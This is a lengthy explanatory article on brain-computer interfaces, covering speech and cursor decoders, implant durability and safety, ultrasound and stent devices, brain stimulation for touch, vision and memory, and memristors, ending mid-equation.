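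Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of the man's motor cortex that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. These devices, called Utah arrays, look like tiny hairbrushes. BrainGate's original version had 100 silicon needles, each 1.5 millimetres long, on a base four millimetres square. Wires carry the signals through his scalp to computers on a cart.

The voltage at each electrode jitters constantly because of noise from distant cells and the electronics. To find spikes, engineers usually filter out the slow changes, measure the typical size of the jitter and set a threshold several times larger. If the jitter is about 10 microvolts, for example, the software might count a spike whenever the voltage dips below −45 microvolts. The software rarely has to identify which neuron fired. It counts the dips at each electrode over a few hundredths of a second and sends the counts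 to the decoder, then does the same for the next moment.

Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converts the latest numbers into a probability for each phoneme, the basic sounds that make up words. English has about 40. To train the network, the researchers show the man a sentence and he tries to say it. They then know which phonemes he attempted and in what order, but not when each one began. The standard solution is to consider every possible timing:

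P(y | x) = Σ over π of p₁(π₁) × p₂(π₂) × … × p_T(π_T)

Here x is the recording, y is the correct sequence of phonemes, and π is one way of spreading that sequence over the T time steps. The term p_t(π_t) is the probability the network gives, at step t, to the phoneme that π places there. The word "me" could be spread over three steps as m-m-ee or m-ee-ee, and the formula adds the probabilities of both. Training adjusts the network to make this total as high as possible across all the practice sentences.

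The phoneme probabilities are often ambiguous, so a language model helps choose the words from a vocabulary of 125,000. In the usual method, the program looks for the sentence W with the highest score:

score = log P(x | W) + λ log P(W)

The first term measures how well the sentence fits the recording, the second measures how likely it is as English, and λ sets the weight of the second. If the signals fit "call my mud" slightly better than "call my mum", the language model will usually still give "call my mum" the higher total score. A drawback of training the stages separately is that a network that makes fewer phoneme errors does not always produce fewer wrong words. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* describes a single network that turns neural activity into whole sentences, so that training can improve every stage together.

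The language model also makes mistakes harder to spot, because part of every decoded sentence comes from the program's knowledge of English rather than from the speaker's brain. One sentence the man rated only "mostly correct" read "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". It is good English, and nobody else in the room could have known that he had meant something different. Such mistakes do little harm while the speaker can check the screen, but they would matter more in a device that acted on its user's thoughts before the user confirmed them.

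The recording also drifts. Electrodes shift slightly against the cells around them and the tissue changes, so the pattern that stood for a sound last week no longer quite matches. The Davis software retrains the decoder in the background as the man uses it. After each utterance, he can correct the text with an eye tracker or a cursor and rate its accuracy. The software can then use the sentences he has confirmed as training examples.

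The words appear on the screen as he speaks, and a synthetic voice modelled on how he sounded before the illness can read the finished sentence aloud. He can also move a cursor by imagining movements of his right hand, even though the electrodes are in the speech area. He scored 2.90 bits a second on the grid test.

### Two years at home

For the first nine months a researcher had to set up each session, and the man used the system for an average of 3.7 hours a day. Once regulators allowed his carers to connect it, his use rose to 9.5 hours a day. Setup took them about 20 minutes, and he could then run it alone for up to 19 hours. By 22.6 months after surgery he had used it for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences, at an average of 56 words a minute.

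In tests where the participant tried to read sentences aloud from a screen, the system decoded more than 99 per cent of the words correctly, at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed the words silently, which tired him less, accuracy was 96.5 per cent at about 50 words a minute. Accuracy was lower in everyday use. He marked 53 per cent of sentences as completely correct at once, corrected another 13 per cent, and rated 26 per cent mostly correct.

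His sentences averaged 10.7 words. If each word had an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, about 90 per cent of the sentences (0.99¹⁰·⁷) would have been perfect. At the silent accuracy of 96.5 per cent, 68 per cent would have been. The 53 per cent he reported corresponds to about 94 per cent accuracy per word. This estimate is rough, because he often ran several sentences together and marked the whole utterance down for a single wrong plural. Still, it suggests that prompted tests overstate how well a decoder performs in ordinary conversation.

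### Neuralink's speech trial and its rivals

A Neuralink trial participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with 5.8 per cent of words wrong and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. 凤凰网 reported that the company plans to enrol about six people and will judge the trial mainly on safety over 12 months. Neuralink has not said what kind of speech it tested, and 虎嗅网 points out that the 75 words a minute could be a peak or an average.

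If Neuralink's participant was reading prompts, the Davis decoder was more accurate, though slower. If the participant was speaking freely, Neuralink's decoder matched the Davis man's estimated everyday accuracy and was a third faster, which would be remarkable for a first week.

虎嗅网 compares both with two academic results from 2023. A Stanford team decoded 62 words a minute and got 23.8 per cent of them wrong. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, reached 78 words a minute with a woman who had a sheet of electrodes on the surface of her brain, though the system's vocabulary was only about a thousand words. Accuracy has therefore improved a great deal in three years, but speed has hardly changed and is still well below the 150 or so words a minute of ordinary conversation. This is probably because these decoders follow attempts to speak, and a person whose muscles barely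 respond can attempt only so many words a minute.

Delays have also become shorter. In earlier work, the Davis researchers turned brain activity directly into sound. Neurotech Reports describes the result as a digital vocal tract with no detectable delay, which let a man with ALS change his intonation and sing simple melodies. Listeners understood only a little over half the words because the system had no language model to correct errors. Paradromics (2026), a competitor of Neuralink, announced in September that the first user of its fully implanted device had spoken in real time in her own words, including to her grandchildren by phone.

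### A cursor trained on 50,000 hours

Neuralink's cursor-control record of 11.32 bits a second came with an advance in calibration that is probably more useful. Participants had been spending about ten minutes a day calibrating the decoder, according to Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*. Meanwhile, the company had accumulated more than 50,000 hours of recordings, most of them not labeled with what the user was trying to do.

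It used these recordings to pretrain encoders, networks that compress the raw signals into a more stable summary. They need no labels because they can learn from the recordings alone, for example by predicting how the activity continues. A small decoder then learns to turn the summary into cursor movements. For some participants, this cut calibration to ten minutes a week. Some decoders kept working for more than three weeks, and in one experiment a participant could use a decoder calibrated about 20 months earlier.

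Six participants set personal records with the new method, and three beat Neuralink's previous best of 10.39 bits a second. The company has also demonstrated a cursor that jumps straight to the object the user seems to be aiming for. The user no longer has to move the cursor as if with a mouse, but still has to choose an object on a screen.

Neuralink eventually wants one model that works for everybody, but models trained on several participants' combined data have not yet improved live control. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) describes a model trained on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans, which improved performance on eight further decoding tasks. Brain activity during movement may therefore be similar enough across brains for a shared model to help, even though electrodes record different cells in each brain.

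The company says its record is higher than most able-bodied people score. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) puts able-bodied mouse users at 8 to 10 bits a second. The comparison covers one skill, selecting lit squares quickly, and sets the best participant's best score against typical scores for mouse users. SecurityLab adds that laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods, so the Davis participant's 2.90 bits a second does not show that his implant carries a quarter as much information as Neuralink's, particularly since surgeons placed it to read speech.

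Attempted finger movements can also be decoded into text. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a system that predicts letters on a standard keyboard as the user tries to move each finger. The faster participant typed 22 words a minute.

| Task | Participant | Speed | Words wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting squares with a cursor | Neuralink's P15 | 11.32 bits a second | — | Łysoń |
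| Typing with attempted finger movements | Person with a spinal cord injury | 22 words a minute | 1.6% | Scientific American |
| Speech, Stanford, 2023 | Person with ALS | 62 words a minute | 23.8% | 虎嗅网 |
| Prompted speech, aloud, Davis | Man with ALS | 31 words a minute | Under 1% | Card and colleagues |
| Prompted speech, silent, Davis | The same man | 50 words a minute | 3.5% | Card and colleagues |
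| Speech, Neuralink, 2026 | Person with ALS | 75 words a minute | 5.8% | 凤凰网 |

### How long implants last

The best evidence from people suggests that implanted electrodes last longer than researchers once feared. The worry was that scar tissue would silence them within a few years, as it often did in monkeys. *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn et al., 2026) analysed 2,289 recording sessions from BrainGate's first 14 participants, who had 20 Utah arrays between them. On average, 35.6 per cent of the electrodes picked up spikes, and this share fell by only seven percentage points over recording periods of up to 7.3 years. That maximum is the length of the longest record, so it doesn't show how long arrays can last.

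An electrode can pick up spikes that carry little information about movement, so the study also measured decoding quality. Its score compares how strongly the decoded movement follows the user's intention with how much it varies at random. An able-bodied person using a computer mouse scores 6.29. The typical array scored about a third of that, and the best three reached 71 per cent of it. Of the 14 arrays with suitable data, 11 stayed useful throughout and three did not. The number of working electrodes explained only part of the difference between arrays, so surgeons cannot guarantee that a patient's array will work well.

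The score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of electrodes. Suppose, for illustration, that an array of 96 electrodes scores 2 and gains 0.3 with every doubling. Matching the mouse's score of 6.29 would take (6.29 − 2) ÷ 0.3, or about 14 doublings, for a total of nearly two million electrodes. Hahn and colleagues likewise conclude that weak arrays would need many orders of magnitude more electrodes, although they could measure the trend only up to 192. Better placement or better decoders might help more than adding electrodes.

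Neuralink's experience also shows that users can manage with few working electrodes. Many of the threads in Noland Arbaugh's brain pulled back after surgery, but he could still control a cursor. Only 10 to 15 per cent of his electrodes were working, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink's and Paradromics' devices are too new for anyone to know how they will perform after seven years. The evidence for Paradromics' device so far is four years of stable recordings from two sheep, which Paradromics (2026) reported in October.

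Safety results are reasonable for people with severe paralysis. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study* reports that 14 people in the BrainGate trial lived with implants for 872 days on average and had 68 device-related problems, six of them serious. Fourteen people are too few to reveal rare complications, which matter a great deal to anyone considering an implant for a healthy brain. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) adds that participant groups in published studies sometimes overlap, follow-up is incomplete, and studies measure exposure differently, so nobody can yet say which design is safest.

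### Reading from inside a blood vessel

The American company Synchron makes the Stentrode, a device that doctors can implant without opening the skull. They insert it into a vein in the neck and guide it to a large vein that runs beside the motor cortex. There it expands against the vessel wall, like the stents that hold open clogged arteries. Its 16 electrodes record the combined activity of many thousands of neurons through the vein wall.

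The signal reaches the electrodes within milliseconds, but it is so blurred that the software has to collect more of it to identify a command reliably. In the first published results, two men with ALS pointed with an eye tracker and used the implant to click. They typed about 14 and 20 correct characters a minute, or roughly three or four words. Paradromics, a competitor, claims that its own device transmits orders of magnitude more information than one in a blood vessel. The company chose the benchmark, but electrodes close to the cells do have a physical advantage.

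In Fierce Biotech's *Synchron and Nvidia set sights on AI model*, Synchron's chief executive, Tom Oxley, described plans for a model trained directly on neural data, "abstracting human cognition at its source". More training data should improve the decoder, but a device beside the motor cortex mainly records activity related to movement, and training cannot recover thoughts that leave no trace in the recording.

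### Reading with ultrasound

Ultrasound companies hope to read the brain without surgery. When neurons fire, nearby blood vessels widen and deliver more blood. An ultrasound probe sends sound into the head and records the echoes from moving red blood cells, and software turns these into a map of blood flow. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), by the start-up Aleph, sets out the case for this approach. Thoughts involve regions all over the brain, and even a thousand electrodes cover at most 0.001 per cent of it. Ultrasound could in principle record a million separate points, each less than a millimetre across.

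That would cover far more of the brain than any implant does, but in much less detail. With 86 billion neurons spread over a million points, each point averages the activity of about 86,000 cells. The blood also responds slowly, starting about a second after the neurons fire and peaking several seconds later. A person says about twelve words in five seconds of ordinary conversation, so the blood responses to those words would overlap.

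The other obstacle is the skull, which weakens and distorts the sound. In June 2026 Aleph published what it believes is the most detailed ultrasound image of blood vessels ever made through an intact human skull. The image depended on tiny gas bubbles infused into the bloodstream. Ultrasound normally can't separate two objects closer together than about one wavelength, which is roughly 0.8 millimetres at a frequency of 2 megahertz. But when the bubbles are sparse enough, software can locate the centre of each one much more precisely, then combine millions of positions into one picture.

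Collecting the data took four minutes, and the picture shows where the vessels are, not what the person was doing. Aleph wants to image brain activity without bubbles, but the signal would be weaker and it could not use this trick to sharpen the picture. It hopes machine learning can recover information that standard processing discards, and is collecting a large dataset to test this.

Researchers have used ultrasound to record brain activity in a man who had a clear plastic window in his skull after a brain injury. They could pick out activity linked to playing a simple video game and strumming a guitar. The researchers included Sumner Norman and Mikhail Shapiro, who later co-founded Merge Labs with Sam Altman and others.

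Merge Labs says it wants to reach neurons with molecules instead of electrodes, and to use ultrasound to carry information in and out. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the approach only as a combination of biology, devices and AI with much higher bandwidth. Shapiro's earlier research suggests how the molecules might work. His laboratory has engineered cells to produce gas-filled protein shells that show up on ultrasound. If neurons could make shells whose echo changed when the cell fired, a probe might detect the firing itself instead of the slower change in blood flow that follows. Delivering the necessary genes to a healthy human brain would be a serious medical intervention, even without a hole in the skull, and Merge has not shown such a system working in a person.

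Bridge Neurotech, founded by the designer of the chip in Neuralink's first implants, is developing a wearable ultrasound device. According to *'The pieces are finally in place'* (Constantin, 2026), the company's first human study is enrolling healthy adults and people with certain artificial skull implants to do simple tasks while the device measures their brain activity. The study should help show how much of the signal passes through ordinary bone.

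### From intended speech to reasoning

All the implants described so far decode attempted or imagined movements. This includes the speech devices, which pick up the commands a person sends or tries to send to the mouth. The speaker has usually decided what to say before the brain produces these commands, so a device that took part in thinking would need access to earlier brain activity.

The encoder in *A cross-species neural foundation model* worked for both attempted and imagined speech, which suggests that the two produce related brain activity. In 2025 a Stanford team led by Erin Kunz and Francis Willett decoded sentences that people with paralysis only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy. The team also asked participants to count coloured shapes on a screen and could detect some of the numbers they were silently counting, though nobody had told them to use inner speech.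 Counting is unusually easy to decode, however, because people tend to do it in words and the researchers knew which words to expect.

Perception is easier to decode because the experimenter knows exactly what the person is seeing. MindEye, which inspired Aleph's founders, reconstructs photographs from brain scans of people looking at them. Some reconstructions are easy to recognise, such as one of a double-decker bus. An image generator supplies much of the detail, as the language model does when speech is decoded.

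The best evidence that a machine can decode meaning from brain activity comes from a 2023 study by Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin. Three people each listened to 16 hours of stories in an MRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen. The researchers trained a model to predict each person's brain response to a given passage. To decode a new scan, they used a language model to generate possible continuations of the text and kept those whose predicted responses best matched the scan. The decoded text often gave the gist of the story in different words. The decoder also worked to some extent when people imagined telling a story or watched a silent film. It therefore captured something more general than sounds or mouth movements. But it needed hours of training data from each person and performed poorly if that person didn't cooperate.

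Others are trying to do this with equipment that is easier to use. nee1r reports in *Research Team Collects 10,000 Hours of Neuro-Language Data* that a team has recorded thousands of people without surgery and trained models to decode the content of their thoughts. The report gives examples of the output, but these can't show how often the models are right, or how much of the text a language model would have produced without brain data.

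There is some evidence that abstract reasoning can also be read out, but it is thinner. In 2022, Esther Kutter and colleagues in Germany recorded single neurons in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes deep in their brains for medical reasons. While the patients did mental arithmetic, some cells fired more during addition and others during subtraction, whether the instruction was a word or a symbol. A program could identify from the firing which operation a patient was doing.

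This is information about an abstract rule, but it only identifies which of two operations the experimenters had assigned, which is at most one bit per sum. It doesn't show how someone arrives at an idea that no one has suggested to them. To show that a device could follow such reasoning, researchers might give people unfamiliar problems and test whether it could identify the approach each person was considering before they said or did anything. They would also have to compare its answers with those of an AI model given the same problem but no data from the person's brain.

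## What can be written into a human brain today

A device that could follow someone's reasoning but not write to their brain would have to answer through a screen or loudspeaker. Merging requires both reading and writing, because a person and a machine think as one system only if each can change what the other does next. In October 2026 the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman called writing to the brain the biggest problem in brain technology, according to AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight*.

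### Why writing is harder than reading

An electrode that records leaves the cells around it alone, and software can untangle a muddled recording later. An electrode that stimulates has to produce the right activity in the tissue itself, but its current spreads in all directions. A common approximation is

I = k r²

where I is the current needed to make a cell fire at distance r from the tip. In animal experiments k is about 1,300 microamps per square millimetre for large cortical cells, though it varies widely. A current of 67 microamps, which is typical of what it takes to make a blind person see a spot of light, would therefore reach cells up to √(67 ÷ 1,300), or 0.23 millimetres, away. A sphere of that radius holds roughly 1,500 neurons. Not all of them fire, and some distant cells do because their fibres pass close to the tip. Neighbouring neurons often have different jobs, and the pulse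 drives them together in a way that normal perception never would.

The device also needs to deliver the right pattern. Bostrom's point that brains share no common code matters more here than it does for reading. To read from a brain, engineers can train a decoder on movements they asked for, but when they write to one, only the user can tell them what a pulse felt like. Still, some codes may be more similar across brains than Bostrom supposed. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, researchers recorded firing patterns from trained rats and replayed them in the hippocampus of other rats, which the brain needs to form new memories. The recipients got better at a working-memory task. The patterns only had to help with a simple choice that all the rats faced, so the result is weak evidence about ideas that people learn in their own ways.

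The current must also be limited because high current densities can damage neurons. Kim, Callier and colleagues (2015) point out in *Sensitivity to microstimulation of somatosensory cortex distributed over multiple electrodes* that this narrows the range of sensations a device can produce. The long-term human record is fairly reassuring for light use. Tu summarises a report on five people who received more than 170 million pulses over 2 to 10 years. On 53 occasions a sensation outlasted the stimulation, usually by less than ten seconds and never painfully. The current needed to produce a sensation rose by an average of 3.67 microamps a year.

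But those people received only 623 hours of stimulation in 27 implant-years, less than four minutes a day. A device that took part in thinking might run for 16 hours a day, about 250 times as long. Tu concludes that the data do not establish a safe exposure for continuous use.

### Electricity, light and sound

Most human experiments use electrical microstimulation, in which fine electrodes inside the cortex deliver trains of brief pulses. Each pulse has two halves that push equal charge in opposite directions, so charge does not build up in the tissue. Electrodes on the brain's surface are less invasive but need far more current, often several thousandths of an amp, and excite a larger area.

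Optogenetics is more selective. Researchers use a virus to give chosen neurons the gene for a light-sensitive protein, and a flash of light then makes those neurons fire but not their neighbours. In animals, shaped light can target individual cells. However, the method requires gene therapy, and brain tissue scatters light within about a millimetre. Human trials have mostly treated the eye.

The American company Science Corporation is trying to avoid both the gene therapy and the damage that probes do. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a cortical biohybrid implant guides goal directed behavior*, Brown, Zappitelli and colleagues placed laboratory-grown, light-sensitive neurons on the surface of the cortex in mice. The mice learned to use flashes of light on the grafted cells as a cue. Living cells might eventually provide many more connections than wires can, but the recipient's brain would have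 to learn what each connection meant.

Focused ultrasound needs no surgery. A device outside the head concentrates sound on one spot, where the pressure changes how readily neurons fire, probably by acting on channels in their membranes. The focus can't be much narrower than the sound's wavelength, which is about three millimetres at 0.5 megahertz, a frequency that passes through bone fairly well. A focus three millimetres wide and 20 long has a volume of almost 100 cubic millimetres and could contain nearly three million cortical neurons. Ultrasound may therefore be able to make a region more or less active, but it is far too coarse to reproduce a pattern of firing within it.

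### Touch

Stimulating the part of the cortex that represents the hand makes people feel something in the hand, even if a spinal injury has blocked its signals to the brain. Researchers can control where the feeling occurs and how strong it is. Verbaarschot, Karapetyan and colleagues (2025), in *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation*, tested whether they could also make it feel like touching a particular object.

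Three men with paralysis used a tablet that showed pictures of a cat, an apple, a towel, a piece of toast and a key. As each man stroked a picture with his left hand, three electrodes fired in sequence and he felt a sensation move across his right hand. Without knowing which control did what, he adjusted the current, its frequency, the burst at the start and end of contact, and the overlap between electrodes until the result felt right. The men gave vivid descriptions, and one reported "smooth silkiness" and warmth from the cat.

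The researchers then replayed the stimulation without the pictures and asked the men which object it represented. The three men chose correctly 36, 37 and 22 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 20 per cent. The two more successful men could at least tell soft objects from hard ones, and were right 66 and 81 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. When the men were asked to identify the objects again three to 17 weeks later, they did no better than chance.

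These scores correspond to very little information. If wrong answers fell evenly on the other four objects, a man who was right 37 per cent of the time received

log₂ 5 + 0.37 log₂ 0.37 + 0.63 log₂ (0.63 ÷ 4) ≈ 0.11 bits

from each touch. The electrodes could carry more than that. The men could easily have invented five distinct buzzes and memorised them, but the researchers had asked for natural sensations. Two of them also gave their answers with 92 to 100 per cent certainty, whether they were right or wrong, so a vivid sensation is no guarantee that the intended message arrived.

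### Vision and Neuralink's Blindsight

Stimulating the visual cortex makes a person see small spots of light called phosphenes. *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array* (Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues, 2021) describes a 57-year-old woman, completely blind for 16 years, who had an array in her visual cortex for six months. Of its 96 electrodes, 88 produced phosphenes, at an average threshold of 66.8 microamps.

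She already saw spontaneous flashes, as many blind people do, so the team mixed 1,000 real stimulations with 500 sham ones to test whether she could tell them apart. She detected 947 of the real ones and reported 23 of the shams. With practice she could recognise some letters, including I, L, C, V and O, according to *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology*.

But unlike pixels, the spots could merge or fail to appear. When the team stimulated two electrodes together, she saw a single larger spot 76.4 per cent of the time. In one series, ten identical pulse trains made the nearby neurons fire more each time, but she saw spots only for the last four. The effect of a pulse evidently depends on activity elsewhere in the brain, which the device could not control.

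An American team has since implanted more electrodes over a wider area. *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing* describes its first two volunteers, who received 400 and 512 electrodes. A third received 544 in an operation announced in October 2026. The team compares the result to looking through the holes of a colander. Laws (2026) reported in *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* that the implant is meant to help with tasks that need some visual guidance, and won't let users read or recognise faces. The review *Advances in neuroprostheses* reports that researchers produced moving phosphenes in monkeys with 1,024 electrodes, and that the animals identified the direction of movement 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

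Neuralink's Blindsight would also turn a camera's images into pulses for the visual cortex. In June 2025 Musk expected the first human implants within six to 12 months, but there had been none by October 2026, AI Shift News reported. In early November he said the engineering was ready and the device was awaiting regulators, according to Edwards (2026), in *Elon Musk says Neuralink's Blindsight device is ready to restore sight*. On 3 December he said the first operation was near. zhangguanghua (2026), in *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*, guesses that it will happen by the end of the year, based partly on the company's past habits. The US Food and Drug Administration gave Blindsight "breakthrough" status in September 2024, which speeds up review but does not mean the agency has found the device safe or effective, according to the same article. Delgado (2026),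 in *Neuralink se acerca a uno de los mayores sueños de Elon Musk*, still described the device as experimental on 4 December, and Neuralink had announced no human implant by 5 December.

Musk says Blindsight will work even for people who have never seen, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness*. Helping them would be much harder than helping the woman in the Spanish study, who had seen normally for decades. In people born blind, the visual cortex develops without images and takes on other functions, so stimulating it may not produce spots they can use as a picture.

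Implants outside the brain have got further. Landymore (2026) reported in *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* that Science Corporation won approval in July 2026 to sell an eye implant in Europe. The implant sends signals through surviving cells in the retina and along the optic nerve to the brain, which interprets them as usual. Cochlear implants use the hearing nerve in much the same way. Engineers know roughly what signals these nerves normally carry, but no nerve carries abstract ideas to the brain, so there is no comparable place to insert them.

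### A prosthesis for memory

A memory prosthesis developed at Wake Forest and the University of Southern California is the closest anyone has come to writing something more abstract. Its volunteers are epilepsy patients who already have electrodes in the hippocampus so doctors can locate their seizures.

The prosthesis imitates one step in forming a memory, in which a part of the hippocampus called CA3 sends signals to another called CA1. Researchers record activity in both areas while the patient memorises pictures, then fit a model that uses recent spikes in CA3 to predict when each CA1 cell will fire. In a later session, the model uses live CA3 activity to predict the CA1 pattern for successful remembering, and the prosthesis stimulates CA1 in that pattern. In the first human test, eight patients' memory scores rose by 35 to 37 per cent over baseline, according to Wake Forest Baptist Medical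 Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018).

Most brain interfaces leave the brain to interpret the device's signals. Brent Roeder told Physics World, in its article *neural prosthetic aims to boost memory*, that his team is trying to imitate the brain's own activity instead.

A larger analysis found a smaller benefit. Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, tested the original model, a newer one or both on 25 patients. The patients had to recognise pictures at least 15 minutes after first seeing them. Those with no history of head injury recognised 81.1 per cent after stimulation intended to help, 70.6 per cent after none, and 71.9 per cent after random or mismatched stimulation. The benefit was greater in patients whose memory was already impaired. However, the researchers left out pictures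 of buildings because the newer model's stimulation had worsened memory for them, and this exclusion raises the average.

The newer model is meant to produce stimulation patterns that carry content. It derives a fixed pattern for each of five categories of picture, such as animals or tools, from the patient's own recordings. If the patterns carry content, the animal pattern should improve memory for pictures of animals but not of tools. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tested this in 14 patients and could compare 67 combinations of patient and category. The matching pattern significantly improved memory in nine of these combinations and worsened it in five. A pattern from the wrong category improved it in seven and worsened it in nine.

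Stimulation thus changed memory about as often with the wrong pattern as with the matching one. Matching patterns had a better ratio of gains to losses, especially in patients with impaired memory and electrodes on both sides of the brain, but each comparison included only a handful of trials. The team concluded that the patterns were less specific than intended. Even a perfect pattern would only have helped patients remember pictures they were looking at, not put new pictures in their heads.

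No trial appears to have shown the enhancement that advocates of merging predict, in which an implant raises a healthy person above their normal ability. The nearest evidence comes from the epilepsy patients with intact memories. In the 2024 study, none of the four who received stimulation on both sides improved in any category. The 2022 average for patients without head injuries is more encouraging, but five of those 11 patients had impaired memories and all had epilepsy. The lack of positive results partly reflects a lack of attempts, because surgeons have had good reason not to put electrodes into healthy brains.

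### Sensations, states and thoughts

Distinguishing between sensations, biased states and thoughts makes these devices easier to judge. A device delivers a sensation if it makes the user feel, see or hear something, which the user then has to interpret. It biases a state if it changes how the brain does what it is already doing, for instance by altering mood, alertness or attention. It delivers a thought if the user comes to understand or believe something specific that they could not have worked out from a sensation, and can use it along with what they already know. *AR might be the key to BCI and eventually emulation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar distinction between inducing a perception and imparting knowledge or skill, and considers the second mostly science fiction.

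The touch and vision implants deliver sensations. A blind user who sees a row of dots as the letter L recognises it using knowledge she already had. Deep brain stimulation, an established treatment for Parkinson's disease, biases the brain's state instead. Its electrodes, placed far below the cortex, change the activity of circuits that control movement, and newer versions adjust the current in response to a brain rhythm. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* names attention as a possible future target for this responsive stimulation. Constant high-frequency stimulation of the hippocampus often impairs memory, according to the review *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*.

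No human experiment has yet put a thought into a brain. The memory prosthesis falls somewhere between doing that and changing the brain's state. Stimulation based on its original model changed the state by helping the hippocampus store whatever the patient was looking at. Its category patterns were meant to specify the content of the memory, but the results with mismatched patterns give little reason to think they did.

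An implant that delivered sensations could play a translation into the user's hearing, as an earpiece does now. The user would understand the conversation but would know no more of the language than before, so this would not be the "downloading" of a language that people often imagine.

An implant that biased the brain's state might make studying more efficient. No one has tested whether the 2022 memory results would carry over to vocabulary or last. If they did both, a learner would retain 81.1 per cent of words at each attempt instead of 70.6 per cent, and would need about 12,300 attempts to learn 10,000 words instead of about 14,200. That would save 13 per cent of the effort, but the learner would still have to study every word.

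A true download of Portuguese would have to create knowledge of the language in the brain. A fluent speaker has linked thousands of words to sounds, meanings, grammar and one another, and the brain stores those links as lasting changes in the strength of synapses. An electrical pulse makes cells fire for a moment. Repeated pulses can strengthen or weaken some synapses, but no existing method can set millions of chosen synapses to specific strengths, and nobody knows which strengths would give a particular person knowledge of Portuguese.

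### The case for two-way interfaces

Some people who hope to speed up AI safety research by making the researchers smarter think that writing to the brain could achieve more than this evidence suggests. In their view, the field set modest goals because it developed around prosthetics. They would train an artificial network to exchange signals with the brain in the brain's own form, rather than send it crude sensations, until the brain treated the network as extra cortex. They argue that the brain can perform only a limited number of processing steps in one rapid sweep, whereas engineers can give an artificial network as many layers as they like.

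The optimists' most specific hope is to expand working memory, the few items a person can keep in mind and manipulate at once. Researchers can already decode what a macaque is holding in working memory using electrodes that cover less than 0.2 per cent of its cortex. A chip could store such patterns for as long as necessary and return them on demand, which the optimists think could expand working memory tenfold. They expect the brain and the network to learn to work together in under a year, perhaps with drugs that restore some of the flexibility of an infant's brain. They consider the electrodes the easy part because manufacturers can already make very dense chips.

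However, packing electrodes more densely won't by itself give a device that many separate channels. By the approximation above, electrode tips less than a few tenths of a millimetre apart would excite many of the same cells at the currents used in the Spanish study. Pairs of electrodes in that study usually produced one spot. Lower currents or optogenetics might reduce the overlap, but researchers would have to show that in people.

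Decoding an item from working memory does not show that a device could put it back. Nobody has yet used stimulation to place even one chosen word in working memory, and the optimists concede that making stored items accessible is harder than decoding them. If a chip returned stored items as sensations, it would work like a quick, private notepad. A notepad can hold 40 items, but its owner can still think about only a few of them together. To enlarge working memory, the device would have to let someone compare and combine many more items at once.

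The plan also depends on finding a brain signal that the network can use to detect its mistakes and learn from them. Its supporters suggest several places where such signals might be, but admit that the question is open.

They have stronger grounds for expecting the brain to adapt. The woman in Fernández and colleagues' study got better at recognising patterns with practice. *The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind volunteer who unexpectedly began to report light and movement after receiving an implant in the visual cortex. A single case can't show why that happened, but it is a reason to take lasting effects of stimulation seriously. Adapting to a new source of sight is still far from making an artificial network part of one's reasoning.

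The best human evidence for combining reading from the brain with writing to it comes from a 2021 University of Pittsburgh study led by Sharlene Flesher and Robert Gaunt. A paralysed man used a brain implant to control a robotic arm, and his median time to complete tasks fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2 when brain stimulation let him feel what the arm touched. Most of the improvement came from spending less time trying to grasp objects. Even crude writing to the brain can therefore make reading from it much more useful, at least when the writing replaces a sense that the user has lost.

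## What memristors could add

A device that reads from the brain and writes to it has to analyse one set of signals and produce another many times a second. If it sits inside the skull, it must do this without warming the tissue. Some engineers think memristors would suit this better than ordinary chips, because a memristor stores a number and computes with it in the same place. Others hope circuits that resemble the brain will connect to it more easily, or eventually take over some of its work.

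### Chua's missing component

Circuit theory deals with voltage, current, charge and magnetic flux. A resistor relates voltage to current, a capacitor relates charge to voltage, and an inductor, such as a coil of wire, relates flux to current. In 1971 the circuit theorist Leon Chua noticed that no known component related flux to charge. He proposed one that would and named it the memristor, short for memory resistor.

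Its defining property, M, is the change in flux for each unit of charge that passes through. Voltage is the rate at which flux changes and current is the rate at which charge passes, so M is also a ratio of voltage to current, which makes it a resistance:

v = M(q) · i

Here v is the voltage, i is the current and q is the net charge that has passed through the device. *A simple test for ideal memristors* (2018) defines the ideal device with the same equation. The equation is Ohm's law with a resistance that depends on past current. When the current stops, q stops changing and the resistance stays where it was, so the device keeps its memory without power.

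In 2008 a Hewlett-Packard team led by Stanley Williams announced that it had made a memristor. The device was a very thin film of titanium dioxide between two electrodes, as Fairfield (2017) explains in *Smarter machines*. Some oxygen atoms are missing from the film, and the gaps they leave carry a positive charge. Current pushes these gaps across the film, and the part that contains many of them conducts well. If x is the fraction of the film's thickness that conducts well, the total resistance is

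M = R_on · x + R_off · (1 − x)

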